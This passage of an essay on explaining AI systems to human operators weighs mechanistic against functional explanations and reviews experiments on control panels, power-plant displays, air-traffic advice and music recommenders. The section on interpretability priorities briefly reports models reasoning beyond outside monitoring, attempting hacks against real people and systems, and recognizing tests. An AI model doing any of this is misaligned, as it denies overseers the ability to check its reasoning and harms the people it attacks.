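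One way to model a machine-learning system is to break an ability into simpler abilities until each corresponds to a part of the system. Budding and Zednik see this strategy in mechanistic interpretability, which they count among the first promising examples of cognitive modeling in AI. Kästner and Crook want explanations of a system's "functional organisation", meaning how its parts work together. The two camps are closer than their slogans imply, since both want to know what the parts contribute. They disagree about whether an account of purpose or behavior is enough if it leaves out the causes.

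The combined position fits engineers better than operators. A radiologist can't reduce the network's response to printed letters, but she can notice that an input has changed, and she too benefits from an account that is right about causes when she does this. A tree that imitated the old program by following the patient's age might have matched its rankings for years, but would have been useless once the mark disappeared. However, Budding and Zednik do not require cognitive models to be interpretable, and say that many of the best are not. An account could meet both of their constraints and still be far too long for an operator to use during a night shift.

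### What interpretability teams now aim for

During 2025 and 2026, two of the leading teams moved away from the goal of finding complete mechanisms. If that goal were achievable, the problem of length might seem less pressing.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the target of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that a full "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can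 solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them more difficult to monitor from outside. Another is that models have done things that call for investigation, including hacking attempts against real people and systems.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favor of "pragmatic interpretability". They had been disappointed by their own and others' progress. Part of the difficulty is that networks compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. The team now judges its work by concrete tasks, and recommends, among others, tasks that use a claimed understanding to make a falsifiable prediction and then test it.

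Gao's and Cammarata's essays show that the change was not universal. The two teams that did change course kept looking inside models but gave up completeness as their main goal. This weakens the mechanistic argument that the mechanism predicts everything, but not the argument that a partial finding, such as the pattern for recognizing tests, can reveal something not visible in the model's behavior. Nor does it directly support functional explanation. These teams also write for people who build and audit models, so their decisions are not evidence about what a radiologist or loan officer should read.

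### Where the two sides predict different results

The two arguments lead to different expectations about how well operators will predict a system's outputs. Experimenters could test these expectations by giving one group of operators a mechanistic explanation and another a functional one, with the same length and reading time, and then asking both groups to predict the outputs.

| What the experimenters vary | Expected if the mechanistic argument is right | Expected if the functional argument is right |
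|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow less like past ones | Readers of the mechanism pull ahead | Readers of the function do at least as well |
| The system departs from its purpose | Readers of the mechanism foresee more of the failures | Both groups miss most of them, because a short mechanistic account leaves them out too |
| The system grows larger, but the texts do not | A good summary of the mechanism keeps most of its value | The summary of the mechanism loses value faster than the statement of function |
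| Developers retrain the system for the same purpose | The old mechanistic account still works, because similar systems develop similar mechanisms | Readers of the old mechanistic account fall behind |

The expectation that mechanisms will carry over after retraining comes from Kästner and Crook, who hope that findings about one language model will often transfer to another. The test set must include enough failures, or the group given functional explanations will score well just by expecting the system to work as intended.

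A fair experiment also needs a third group, which receives an equally long description of the system's behavior across varied conditions but no explanation. Friedman and Duede's position suggests this group should do well. If it predicted the system's behavior on unfamiliar inputs as well as the other two groups, operators would have little reason to prefer either kind of explanation to a description for making predictions.

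## What operators of control panels and process plants gained from explanations

From the 1980s onward, psychologists and engineers ran similar experiments on control panels and simulated power plants. None of these systems used machine learning, and their designers knew exactly how they worked. The experiments therefore show how a correct explanation can help an operator.

### A control panel learned by rote or by layout

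In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make one of four lights flash on a small panel with a power switch, a selector and two push buttons. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned a "device model", a mental model of what is inside the machine. They read that the panel controlled the starship Enterprise's phaser bank, a ray weapon, and studied a diagram of how power flowed through it.

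Power flows through the switch to an energy booster, which feeds a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and each accumulator has its own firing button. One light shows that power is coming in. The booster, the main accumulator and the phaser bank each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving energy. The secondary accumulator has no light.

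Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In a malfunction, the operator had to either fire another way or report that firing was impossible. Kieras and Bovair put needless steps into four of the procedures to see who would leave them out. Participants took one test straight after training, another in which they were asked to find shortcuts, and a third a week later.

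| Measure | Taught the layout | Taught by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The groups differed most clearly when they were asked for shortcuts. Rote learners' accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when they tried to simplify what they had memorized, while the other group's accuracy stayed just above 80%.

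People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn the device model, more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved them over the ten procedures. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, they would have needed about fifteen procedures to make up the time spent learning the model. The savings were also uneven, since the groups' learning times differed significantly on only three procedures: the first one, and the first in which each accumulator failed and the operator had to switch to the other.

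The layout group's advantage on the accumulator procedures may also have come partly from advice rather than from anything they inferred. Before the malfunction training, the group read an extra passage, which included the remark that if one accumulator fails, the obvious thing to do is to try the other.

### One malfunction, step by step

Suppose the command is to fire using the secondary accumulator. The operator turns on the power, and the lights for incoming power, the booster and the main accumulator come on. She sets the selector to the secondary accumulator and presses its button, but nothing happens. The booster's light is on, so the fault must be in either the secondary accumulator, which has no light, or the phaser bank. The main accumulator is charged and has its own path to the phaser bank, so she sets the selector to it and presses its button. If the phasers fire, the secondary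 accumulator was broken, but if they don't, the phaser bank must be broken, and she reports the fault.

Someone who knows the layout can work all of this out without having seen the malfunction before, while a rote learner has to remember a sequence of eight steps. Rote learners took an average of 380 seconds to master this procedure, and the layout group took 137. A week later, 63% of the rote learners and everyone in the layout group carried it out correctly.

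Now suppose the command is to use the main accumulator. Its light is on, the operator presses its button, and again nothing happens. This time the accumulator is working, so the phaser bank must be at fault and trying the secondary accumulator is pointless. After a week, only 11% of the layout group and 21% of the rote learners handled this case correctly. Most people tried the secondary accumulator anyway. Kieras and Bovair suggest that they had merged the malfunction procedures into a habit of trying both accumulators before giving up.

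The layout contained everything needed for the right answer, so people can have an adequate explanation and still not reason from it. It also seems to have encouraged people to conclude wrongly that firing was impossible, and so not press a firing button. This mistake made up 28% of the layout group's errors but only 5% of the rote learners'.

### Thinking aloud at the panel

If people in the layout group were inferring the procedures, they should be able to work them out without being taught them. Kieras and Bovair tested this with ten new participants, five of whom learned the layout. All ten had to figure out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud.

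The shortest way to fire with the main accumulator takes seven actions, because the selector has to pass through another position on the way there and back. Participants who had the layout averaged 7.4 actions on their first attempt. Four of the five participants without it first found the five-action procedure for the secondary accumulator, and they needed 26 actions. On their first run through the malfunctions, participants without the layout tried an average of 23.1 actions per case, compared with 9.2 for those who had it.

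People without the layout explained their actions as search strategies, such as working from left to right. Some suspected that the machine failed on every other trial, or that the experimenters were tricking them. Four of the five people without the layout expressed confusion or frustration, while nobody in the layout group did. Even the layout group's mistakes made sense. For example, one man tried to fire before turning on the power to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

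By their third run, though, the participants without the layout needed only 8.2 actions per case, about as many as the layout group had needed on its second run (8.4). Through trial and error, they had in effect built their own behavior description, which was enough to work such a small machine efficiently. They could learn this way because the panel had only ten situations and mistakes had no consequences.

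### Relevance over depth

Kieras and Bovair proposed that knowing how a device works helps only if it allows the operator to infer what to do. The knowledge can be shallow. Nobody told the participants how an accumulator stores energy, and they did not need to know. Hardly anyone who makes a telephone call understands the switching network, and understanding it would not help, because the procedure is short and the telephone makes most of it obvious. On this view, a device model is useful when people face a new device, a new goal, a malfunction or a half-forgotten procedure, but not when they already know what to do.

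The first two experiments could not establish this because the layout group had received an exciting story, some reasons for the design, and the connections between controls and components together. A further experiment separated them. Kieras and Bovair (1984) reported it briefly in a journal article, and *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) gave the full account.

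Thirty people, divided into four groups, had to work out the procedures for the ten situations. The first group got the story and the connections. The second got only the connections, with part names such as "buffer" and "pulser" that didn't indicate what the parts were for. The third read about the principles behind the phaser, including how matter and antimatter release energy and how "energon rings" store it, but learned nothing about the controls. The fourth got no explanation.

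| What people learned beforehand | Actions tried per situation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the device | 24.3 |
| Story and general principles, no controls | 17.7 |
| Connections between controls and components, no story | 6.3 |
| Story and connections | 6.3 |

The story made no difference to people who knew the connections. For those who did not, the drop from 24.3 to 17.7 was not statistically significant. But each of those conditions had five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

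People in the experiment got little from principles and purposes that they could not connect to the controls, but this does not mean that all principles and purposes are useless to operators. The principles in the energon text had no bearing on any switch. The text about connections did include one principle, that power flows along the paths in the diagram and stops at a broken part, and Kieras counts it as part of what made inference possible. Everyone also knew the purpose that mattered for the task, to make the light flash.

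Kieras also wrote a computer program that operates the panel from a description of the connections. It starts with the light that must flash and traces the connections backward to a source of power, recording each control to set. The program has 59 rules, most of which would apply to any similar device. Operating the panel takes so few rules that this helps explain why people with no technical background could use the layout after a short lesson.

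### Rasmussen's five levels

A power plant has thousands of components, so an operator can't trace every path through it, as they could on a panel with two buttons. Rasmussen's answer was the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the plant at several levels. Ham and Yoon, two engineers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, worked out the levels for the secondary cooling system of a nuclear plant. This system uses heat from the reactor to turn water into steam, drives turbines with the steam, and condenses it back into water. The middle column of this table gives Rasmussen's names for the levels.

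| What the level describes | Name | In the cooling system |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant is for | Functional purpose | Produce the electricity demanded, and stay safe |
| First principles the plant obeys | Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy in the steam generators and condensers |
| Standard engineering functions | Generalized function | Heating, cooling, mass flow, feedback control |
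| What the equipment does | Physical function | Steam generation, condensation, flow control, turbine operation |
| What the equipment looks like and where it is | Physical form | Appearance, condition and location of each component |

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, explain that "why" and "how" connect the levels of the hierarchy. For the flow of water into a steam generator, the level above gives the reason, which is to balance the steam going out, and the level below gives the means, which are pumps and valves. An operator can start with a purpose that is at risk and follow the links down to the few components that could be responsible, ignoring the rest of the plant. In the terms used for machine-learning systems, the top of the hierarchy provides a functional explanation, the balances provide a principle-level explanation, and the lower levels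 provide much of a mechanistic explanation.

The balances do something that component readings cannot do individually. The mass of water M in a steam generator changes at the rate

dM/dt = inflow − outflow.

Suppose the gauges show 500 kilograms of water entering each second and 500 kilograms leaving as steam, yet the water level keeps rising. Each reading might look normal, but together they mean that water is getting in some other way or a gauge is wrong. A burst tube carrying reactor coolant through the steam generator would have this effect. The operator can tell that something has failed even if they have never seen this failure and the designers did not foresee it.

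Vicente and Rasmussen argue for the hierarchy on the grounds that conservation of mass and energy holds whatever has broken, so operators can reason from it when their procedures no longer apply. They accept that a display can still leave out a property that becomes important after an unexpected change. In their example, a person ties shoelaces by remote control using meters that show only the positions of the laces, the shoe and the robot arms. If a lace snapped, it would help to have a reading of its tension, which nobody had thought to include.

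### Displays that add functions to component data

Traditional control rooms gave each sensor its own gauge and left operators to infer the state of the whole plant. Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative, ecological interface design, displays the higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy so that operators can see them at a glance. Early tests used DURESS, a simulated plant that heats and stores water in two reservoirs.

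Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, compared a display of physical data with one that also included functional variables. Participants watched the plant run, diagnosed what had happened and recalled its state. He concluded that the fuller display gave more support because it better matched the mental models of people trained in the underlying physics. Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, again found that the fuller display better supported problem solving, and found some evidence that people needed theoretical knowledge to benefit fully. Those who diagnosed faults well tended to start at a high level and work down, as Rasmussen's theory predicts. Previous experience with DURESS, however, predicted performance better than any of the participants'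 other background characteristics.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a longer study, also found an advantage for an ecological display over a conventional piping diagram, using a later version of DURESS. Participants started up, tuned and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Individuals differed a great deal, but overall people handled faults faster with the ecological display.

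In all of these comparisons, the added information is hard to separate from the graphics that conveyed it. Vicente and Rasmussen argued in 1990 that experiments should settle only the form of a display, and that designers should determine its content by analysis. Ham and Yoon tested the content itself in *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks*. They presented everything as plain text and numbers, so their displays differed in what they included and how they grouped it. Every display gave the plant's purposes and its component data.

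| Task | Information added to the display | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose faults | Engineering functions, or balances | Both helped, and functions helped more |
| Diagnose faults | Functions, functions with balances, or both grouped by their links | No clear difference on most measures |
| Run the plant, diagnose faults and compensate for them | The same three, with the links made more explicit | Balances helped markedly, and explicit links helped further |

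Ham and Yoon attribute the weaker result for balances in the first experiment to the missing level. Operators had data on pumps and valves and on mass and energy, but nothing connecting the two. The energon text had a similar problem, because a principle is of limited use to people who cannot trace it to the equipment.

The later experiments suggest that the task also matters. Both included the same display with functions and the same display with functions plus balances, but the balances made a clear difference only when people had to run the plant as well as diagnose it. The benefit of explicit links is harder to interpret because Ham and Yoon changed both the task and the layout of the links between the two experiments, and either change could have made the links useful.

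The better displays may have helped simply because they contained more information. Ham and Yoon reply that extra information does not automatically help, and cite earlier work by Yoon and Hammer in which it made diagnosis worse. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves unclear which property of the information helped. A comparison with displays that added an equal amount of component data would have been more informative.

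### Licensed operators in a full simulator

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that Ham and Yoon's participants were university students. For their own study, they recruited six crews of licensed operators from a nuclear plant and tested them in a full simulator of its boiling water reactor. Each crew worked with three kinds of display: a computerized copy of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version of that copy, and an ecological display. The plant's procedures covered the faults in only half of the scenarios. An expert scored the operators' actions against solutions written in advance.

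The ecological display had a marked advantage only when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm, while a fault that the procedures did not cover was developing. In all other situations the differences were negligible. The theory had predicted an advantage after the alarm too. Lau and colleagues suggest that it did not appear because operators were by then mostly carrying out control actions, for which all three displays used the same controls.

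The study had only six crews, and its result is not a simple comparison of scores because the analysis statistically adjusted for workload. But the result fits the earlier studies well. Functional information helped operators when they had not been prepared for the fault, but helped little when a procedure already gave them the answer.

### Better diagnosis without better decisions

People in the plant studies ran the machinery themselves, but an operator of a machine-learning system more often has to judge advice that a computer has already produced. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues studied a case closer to that in *Ecological interface design* (2017), with 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology. The participants knew the display from earlier work, but none was a professional air-traffic controller.

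Participants watched simulated air traffic while a computer recommended changes of course. They could accept or reject each recommendation, but if they did neither within 30 seconds, the computer carried it out. They could open a circular diagram for any aircraft, showing the headings and speeds it could take. Each nearby aircraft appeared in the diagram as a triangle covering the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the two aircraft too close together.

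In half of the test runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The main screen used radar and showed the aircraft in the right place, but the computer drew the triangles from the broadcast data. The faulty triangle could make an unsafe gap look safe, and three of the four recommendations in those runs were wrong. Eight participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The other eight had to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

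In complex traffic, significantly more people with the highlighted links identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with its data, but the difference was not significant in simple traffic. The evidence is modest because the groups were small and the p-value was 0.046 in a study that tested many outcomes.

Their decisions did not improve correspondingly. The group with links rejected somewhat more of the wrong recommendations, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted wrong advice quite often. Participants could control an aircraft manually only after the computer had made a recommendation about it. Ten of the 16 participants, including most of those with links, used the accept and reject buttons mainly to get control, and then steered the aircraft as they preferred, whether or not anything was wrong. In runs without a fault, participants gave about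 55% more commands than the task required.

Borst and colleagues think the links may have encouraged this by letting people see solutions other than the computer's. The results don't establish this, because some participants without links did the same, and the group with links gave slightly fewer commands overall. Still, an explanation that helps people find faults could also make them more inclined to change a sound recommendation.

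An accepted recommendation can also be a poor sign of what the operator believed. An operator who accepted bad advice in order to override it a moment later would look the same in the record of button presses as one who had been fooled.

### What carries over to machine learning

The lesson about relevance applies most directly to neural networks. An explanation of a network should connect something the operator can see or change to something she has to decide. In the invented X-ray case, "the letters add 0.25 to the score, and films above 0.70 go to the top" does this. A page on how neural networks adjust their settings during training would be true, but like the text about energon rings, it would give the radiologist little help with her decisions.

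The layout results also apply to the software around a model, because engineers design that software and can diagram it. Suppose an assistant answers questions either from a search tool or from what its model learned in training, and a light shows whether the search tool is working. If the light is off and the assistant quotes today's exchange rate, an operator who knows the layout can infer that the figure didn't come from a search and look it up elsewhere. She doesn't need to know how the network works, just as the people using the control panel didn't need to know how an accumulator stored energy.

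The comparison does not hold inside the network. Each component on the panel had one job and either worked or did not, whereas the parts of a trained network have no assigned jobs. More importantly, a network's errors usually aren't breakdowns. A leak in a steam generator throws the readings out of balance, but when an image classifier calls a labeled apple a phone, every multiplication inside it is correct, so there is no failed part for a light to indicate.

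There is also no known law that exposes faults in a trained model as the mass balance does in a process plant. Checking that a typical classifier's probabilities for its possible answers add up to one doesn't help the operator detect errors, because they add up to one even when the answer is wrong. Conservation laws allowed Vicente and Rasmussen to promise help with faults that no one had foreseen. But a principle-level explanation of a network usually generalizes from its past behavior or states what its developers intended, and either kind can fail in the unfamiliar case where the operator needs it.

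In some jobs, operators can check a model's output against the physical laws that govern their work, without knowing how the model produced it. Participants in the air-traffic study could check each of the computer's recommendations against the positions and speeds of the aircraft. A plant operator could likewise reject a network's forecast if it violated the energy balance. Loan officers reading a risk score and radiologists looking at a queue of X-rays have no equation that a correct output must satisfy.

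## A music recommender explained in more and less detail

A song recommendation, like a loan applicant's risk score, can't be checked against an equation. Between 2012 and 2015, Todd Kulesza and several colleagues ran three experiments on whether explaining how such programs work helps their users. No one's safety was at stake, but the participants did much of what operators do. They formed an idea of how the program worked, judged its output and, in two of the experiments, tried to correct it.

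### How the recommender chose songs

The recommender in the 2013 experiment worked in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched the listening records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste overlapped most with that list. It then took the 20 other artists these users played most. This nearest-neighbor method predicts someone's taste from the people most like them.

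The next stage used 100 decision trees to choose from 500 songs, the 25 most popular by each artist. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a song is louder than a certain level, that ends in a prediction. The training data consisted of 1,500 songs popular with the similar listeners and 1,500 popular with people who played none of the same artists. Each tree was trained on a different random selection of these songs. If 93 trees predicted the participant would like Nirvana's "Breed", the program reported 93% confidence. The eight songs with the highest confidence became the playlist.

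### True explanations and full explanations

Kulesza and colleagues took the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic. Soundness is how accurately each statement in an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

It would be unsound to explain that the recommender chose a song for its danceability alone. The researchers produced such explanations by training a one-question tree to imitate the votes of the 100 trees, then presenting that question as the reason. The simple tree may give the same results as the recommender for many songs, but the real trees also used tempo, loudness, key and other features. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the simple tree can have a good deal of behavioral faithfulness but very little explanatory faithfulness.

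An incomplete explanation might name five of the 15 similar listeners and leave out how the program chose songs based on similar listeners. Every statement would be true, but a reader could not work out why the playlist included an artist none of those five played.

The experiment compared four versions, all on paper:

| Version | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Other information |
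|---|---|---|---|
| True and full | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 | Confidence, flowchart of the whole process |
| True but partial | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 | None |
| Middling | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | Confidence |
| Oversimplified but full | One question trained to imitate the 100 trees | 15 | Confidence, flowchart of the whole process |

Everyone also received a list of the song features that the program could use. Even the fullest version left out 96 of the 100 trees.

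### What 17 listeners understood

The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to their playlists with the explanations beside them. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the program had recommended it, and at the end they filled in a questionnaire. Each participant's mental-model score was the number of correct statements they made minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, saying that the program had found people with similar taste counted as correct, while saying that it had listened to the singer's tone of voice counted as incorrect.

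Readers of the true and full version got three of the top four scores, and the best score was 8.4. On the questionnaire, only they correctly described how the program chose songs. Most readers of the middling version scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that version to be the best compromise and the true and full one to overload people.

Completeness seems to have mattered more than soundness. Readers of the two complete versions made an average of 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect remarks about song features, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. Readers of the true but partial version formed some of the worst mental models. People who saw the real trees looked at them repeatedly and expressed, on average, more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others (7.0 against 3.3). They also consulted the flowchart about half as often as readers of the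 oversimplified version did. The detail therefore took more attention, even though the people given the most material understood the most.

Some of the extra material did not help. Only two participants mentioned the confidence figure, once each. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, even though they had the full list of features. One woman reread the list several times and still asked whether the program used lyrics.

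Oversimplifying made the explanations less credible. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who had read the one-question explanations. One of them complained about loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". This group correctly judged the explanations to be unsound but wrongly judged them to be incomplete. Yet on average they rated their explanations as the most worthwhile for the effort, so a designer who asked only whether the explanations were worth reading would have chosen the version that readers trusted least.

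These results are suggestive at most. Each version had four readers, except the middling one, which had five. If the versions made no difference, one of the four groups would still take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The scoring also favored people whose version gave them more true statements to repeat. It measured how well people described the recommender, and nobody had to predict which songs it would choose for a new list of artists.

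### Five days with a correctable radio station

An earlier, larger experiment let people act on what they had learned. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use an internet radio program called AuPair for five days. Participants started a station by naming an artist and could then correct it by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, asking for more or less music that fitted a certain word, or ruling out a whole decade.

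Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. For 30 of the participants, the researchers added 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it decided which artists were similar. It compared the words that people used about each artist and gave rare words more weight. In the usual version of this method, called tf-idf, the weight of a word for an artist is

weight = (how often the word occurs in texts about the artist) × ln(N / n),

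where N is the number of artists and n is the number whom the word describes. Suppose that "oldies" describes 1,000 of 5,300 artists and "Merseybeat" describes 10. If both words occur equally often in texts about the Beatles, "Merseybeat" has nearly four times the weight, because ln(530) is 6.27 and ln(5.3) is 1.67. A listener who knows this will steer the station with the rare word.

The test of understanding had six questions. In each, people read a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. This is close to counterfactual simulation, since people had to predict what a change would do. Scores ranged from −24 to 24 and gave more weight to more confident answers.

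People who had learned how the program worked scored significantly higher, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so five days of use didn't make up for the missing lesson. It did raise the untaught group's confidence in its understanding, from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. That was almost as high as the taught group's confidence, which went from 5.6 to 5.3.

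The link to successful correction is much weaker. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and a high final score did not predict satisfaction or a belief that correcting the station had been worth the effort. Improvement in a person's score over the five days did predict that belief, but it accounted for only 7% of the variation. In the taught group, people whose scores improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), while in the untaught group the two were essentially uncorrelated (0.01).

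People who enjoy adjusting a station may learn from doing it, so making corrections may have improved their mental models rather than the reverse. Kulesza and colleagues reply that the untaught group should then have shown the same link. But with groups of about 30, chance could easily produce a difference between correlations as large as this one (p is about 0.13). The study also couldn't measure whether the corrections were good, because the only standard for a playlist is the listener's taste. The study is good evidence that a short lesson on how the recommender works improves mental models, but not that better mental models lead to better corrections.

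### Correcting a classifier that sorts messages

The next experiment used a task with right answers. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. The program began with only five labeled messages in each folder.

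The program was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. In terms of odds, its calculation is

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (the ratio for each word, multiplied together),

where a word's ratio is how much more common it is in hockey messages than in baseball messages. Suppose the folders are the same size and a message contains one telling word, "Stanley", which is four times as common in hockey messages. The odds are 4 to 1, so the program is 80% confident that the message is about hockey. If the baseball folder held four times as many messages as the hockey folder, the odds would fall to 1 to 1.

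Forty participants saw this calculation on screen. The most informative words appeared in larger type, a bar chart compared the sizes of the folders, and another panel listed every word the program used. People could add or remove words, or drag a bar to give a word more weight. If they doubled the ratio for "Stanley", the odds in the example would become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The other 37 participants saw no explanations and could teach the program only by putting messages in the right folder.

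| Average result | Explanations and editable words | Labeling only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Part of the score for less obvious words (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Part of the score for folder sizes (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) with the words in use during the task | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (F1) with every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

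F1 measures a classifier's accuracy, penalizing it both for wrongly including messages in a folder and for missing ones that belong there. A perfect classifier scores 1. During the session, people with explanations produced a classifier with a higher F1 score than people without them, and needed less than half as many actions for the same improvement. They did not report that the task was more work.

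The last row shows the opposite result. Kulesza and colleagues afterwards retrained each classifier on every word in the messages a person had labeled, and the people who had only labeled messages then had the better classifiers. They had labeled almost four times as many messages and never did better after equal numbers of actions, so their advantage came from labeling more. Someone with few examples gains from editing the words, but someone who can label hundreds of messages quickly may get a better classifier without understanding it.

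The difference in mental-model scores is also hard to interpret. The test asked people how the program would sort new messages on other topics, and why. Only the group with explanations received a sheet showing the important words in those messages. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having an explanation during the test, which is still useful if operators will have one at work. The markers graded only the reasons, because people might have guessed the folder.

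The same 40 people received both the explanations and the ability to edit words, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Across all 77 participants, those with higher mental-model scores tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

### Why knowing the mechanism could help

These programs were simple enough to describe truthfully, partly because the researchers chose them for that reason. Kulesza and colleagues point out that explaining a neural network as a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, and explaining a model with 10,000 features by its ten most important ones makes it less complete. They avoided both problems by starting their classifier with ten words, after checking that using up to 50 would not make it more accurate. The classifier used only those words and the sizes of the folders as evidence.

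The participants could also act on what they read, as Kieras and Bovair's participants could with the layout of their control panel. In the message experiment, people could edit the words and understood them well. Most people in both groups did not answer any question about folder sizes correctly, even though one group had a bar chart of the sizes on the screen, possibly because they could not drag its bars. The researchers suggest only that the chart failed to inform people or attract their attention.

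Where people lack such control, an accurate explanation may feel useless. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), one of 19 participants remarked that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control". People can also control a system without understanding it. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes people who corrected a model's predictions by turning its internal components up or down. One participant fixed an error caused by misleading text in four attempts, without recognizing the problem or identifying the component responsible. When a system responds immediately to every adjustment, trial and error can replace a mental model, as it eventually did on the control panel. Trial and error works poorly for a radiologist, who can't adjust the program and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right.

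### Modern recommenders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2013 experiment with a modern recommender. The closest is *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), a film study with 326 participants. Its recommender treats each person as a mixture of five types of viewer and predicts a rating by averaging the types' ratings in those proportions. If someone is 70% a type that would give a film 5 and 30% a type that would give it 3, the prediction is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. A language model wrote explanations based either on this calculation or on films the person had liked, which the recommender does not use directly.

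People rated the explanations based on liked films as slightly more transparent, although these did not reflect how the recommender worked. This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that people distrusted unsound explanations. But readers may notice unsoundness only when an explanation looks odd, and "because you liked *Interstellar*" sounds more plausible than "loudness" given as the reason for song after song. The comparison also put the explanations based on the recommender's actual workings at a disadvantage, because Manderlier and colleagues had told the language model not to mention the viewer types' weights, and the resulting texts mostly praised the film. They collected only ratings and did not test anyone's mental model.

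*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which half of 102 people could see the political interests that a news recommender had inferred about them and change these with sliders. Seeing the inferred interests made people more aware of how one-sided their news was. Those who started with extreme articles were more likely than the comparison group to move toward milder ones, but those who started with milder articles were somewhat more likely to move toward the extremes. The data were collected in 2021 with a fairly simple recommender, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

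A newer approach tries to add parts that people could adjust to a more complex recommender. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) inserted a network that rewrites a user's profile as a small number of active units, and labeled the units with tags such as "love story" or "David Lynch". Turning up a unit moves the recommendations toward its theme. In their labeling experiments, the network had 8,192 units, but at most 16 were active for any one person. An explanation of one person's recommendations could therefore be nearly as short as the ten-word list in the message experiment.

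Whether such an explanation would be sound depends on the labels. One unit was the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi", probably partly because people had given all three tags to the first *Star Wars* film. The extra network also changes the system it explains. With 32 active units, the best-suited recommender kept about 95% of its original accuracy, while another type lost much more. Spišák and colleagues tested the controls on stored records of films and songs and did not ask any users to predict or correct the recommendations.

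## A price model with its formula shown or hidden

In the music and message experiments, people who received an explanation often received something else with it, such as controls for correcting the program. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) changed only how they presented a model and kept its predictions the same. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from an online work platform. They pre-registered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they could not choose them after seeing the results.

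### The task

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. Most also saw a prediction from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact by a fixed number and adds up the results.

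One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight facts. With each version, half of the participants saw the formula and half saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers made the two versions about equally accurate and chose ordinary apartments for which both predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

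The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practiced on ten apartments and learned the real prices. They then judged twelve more, the last two with strange layouts. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

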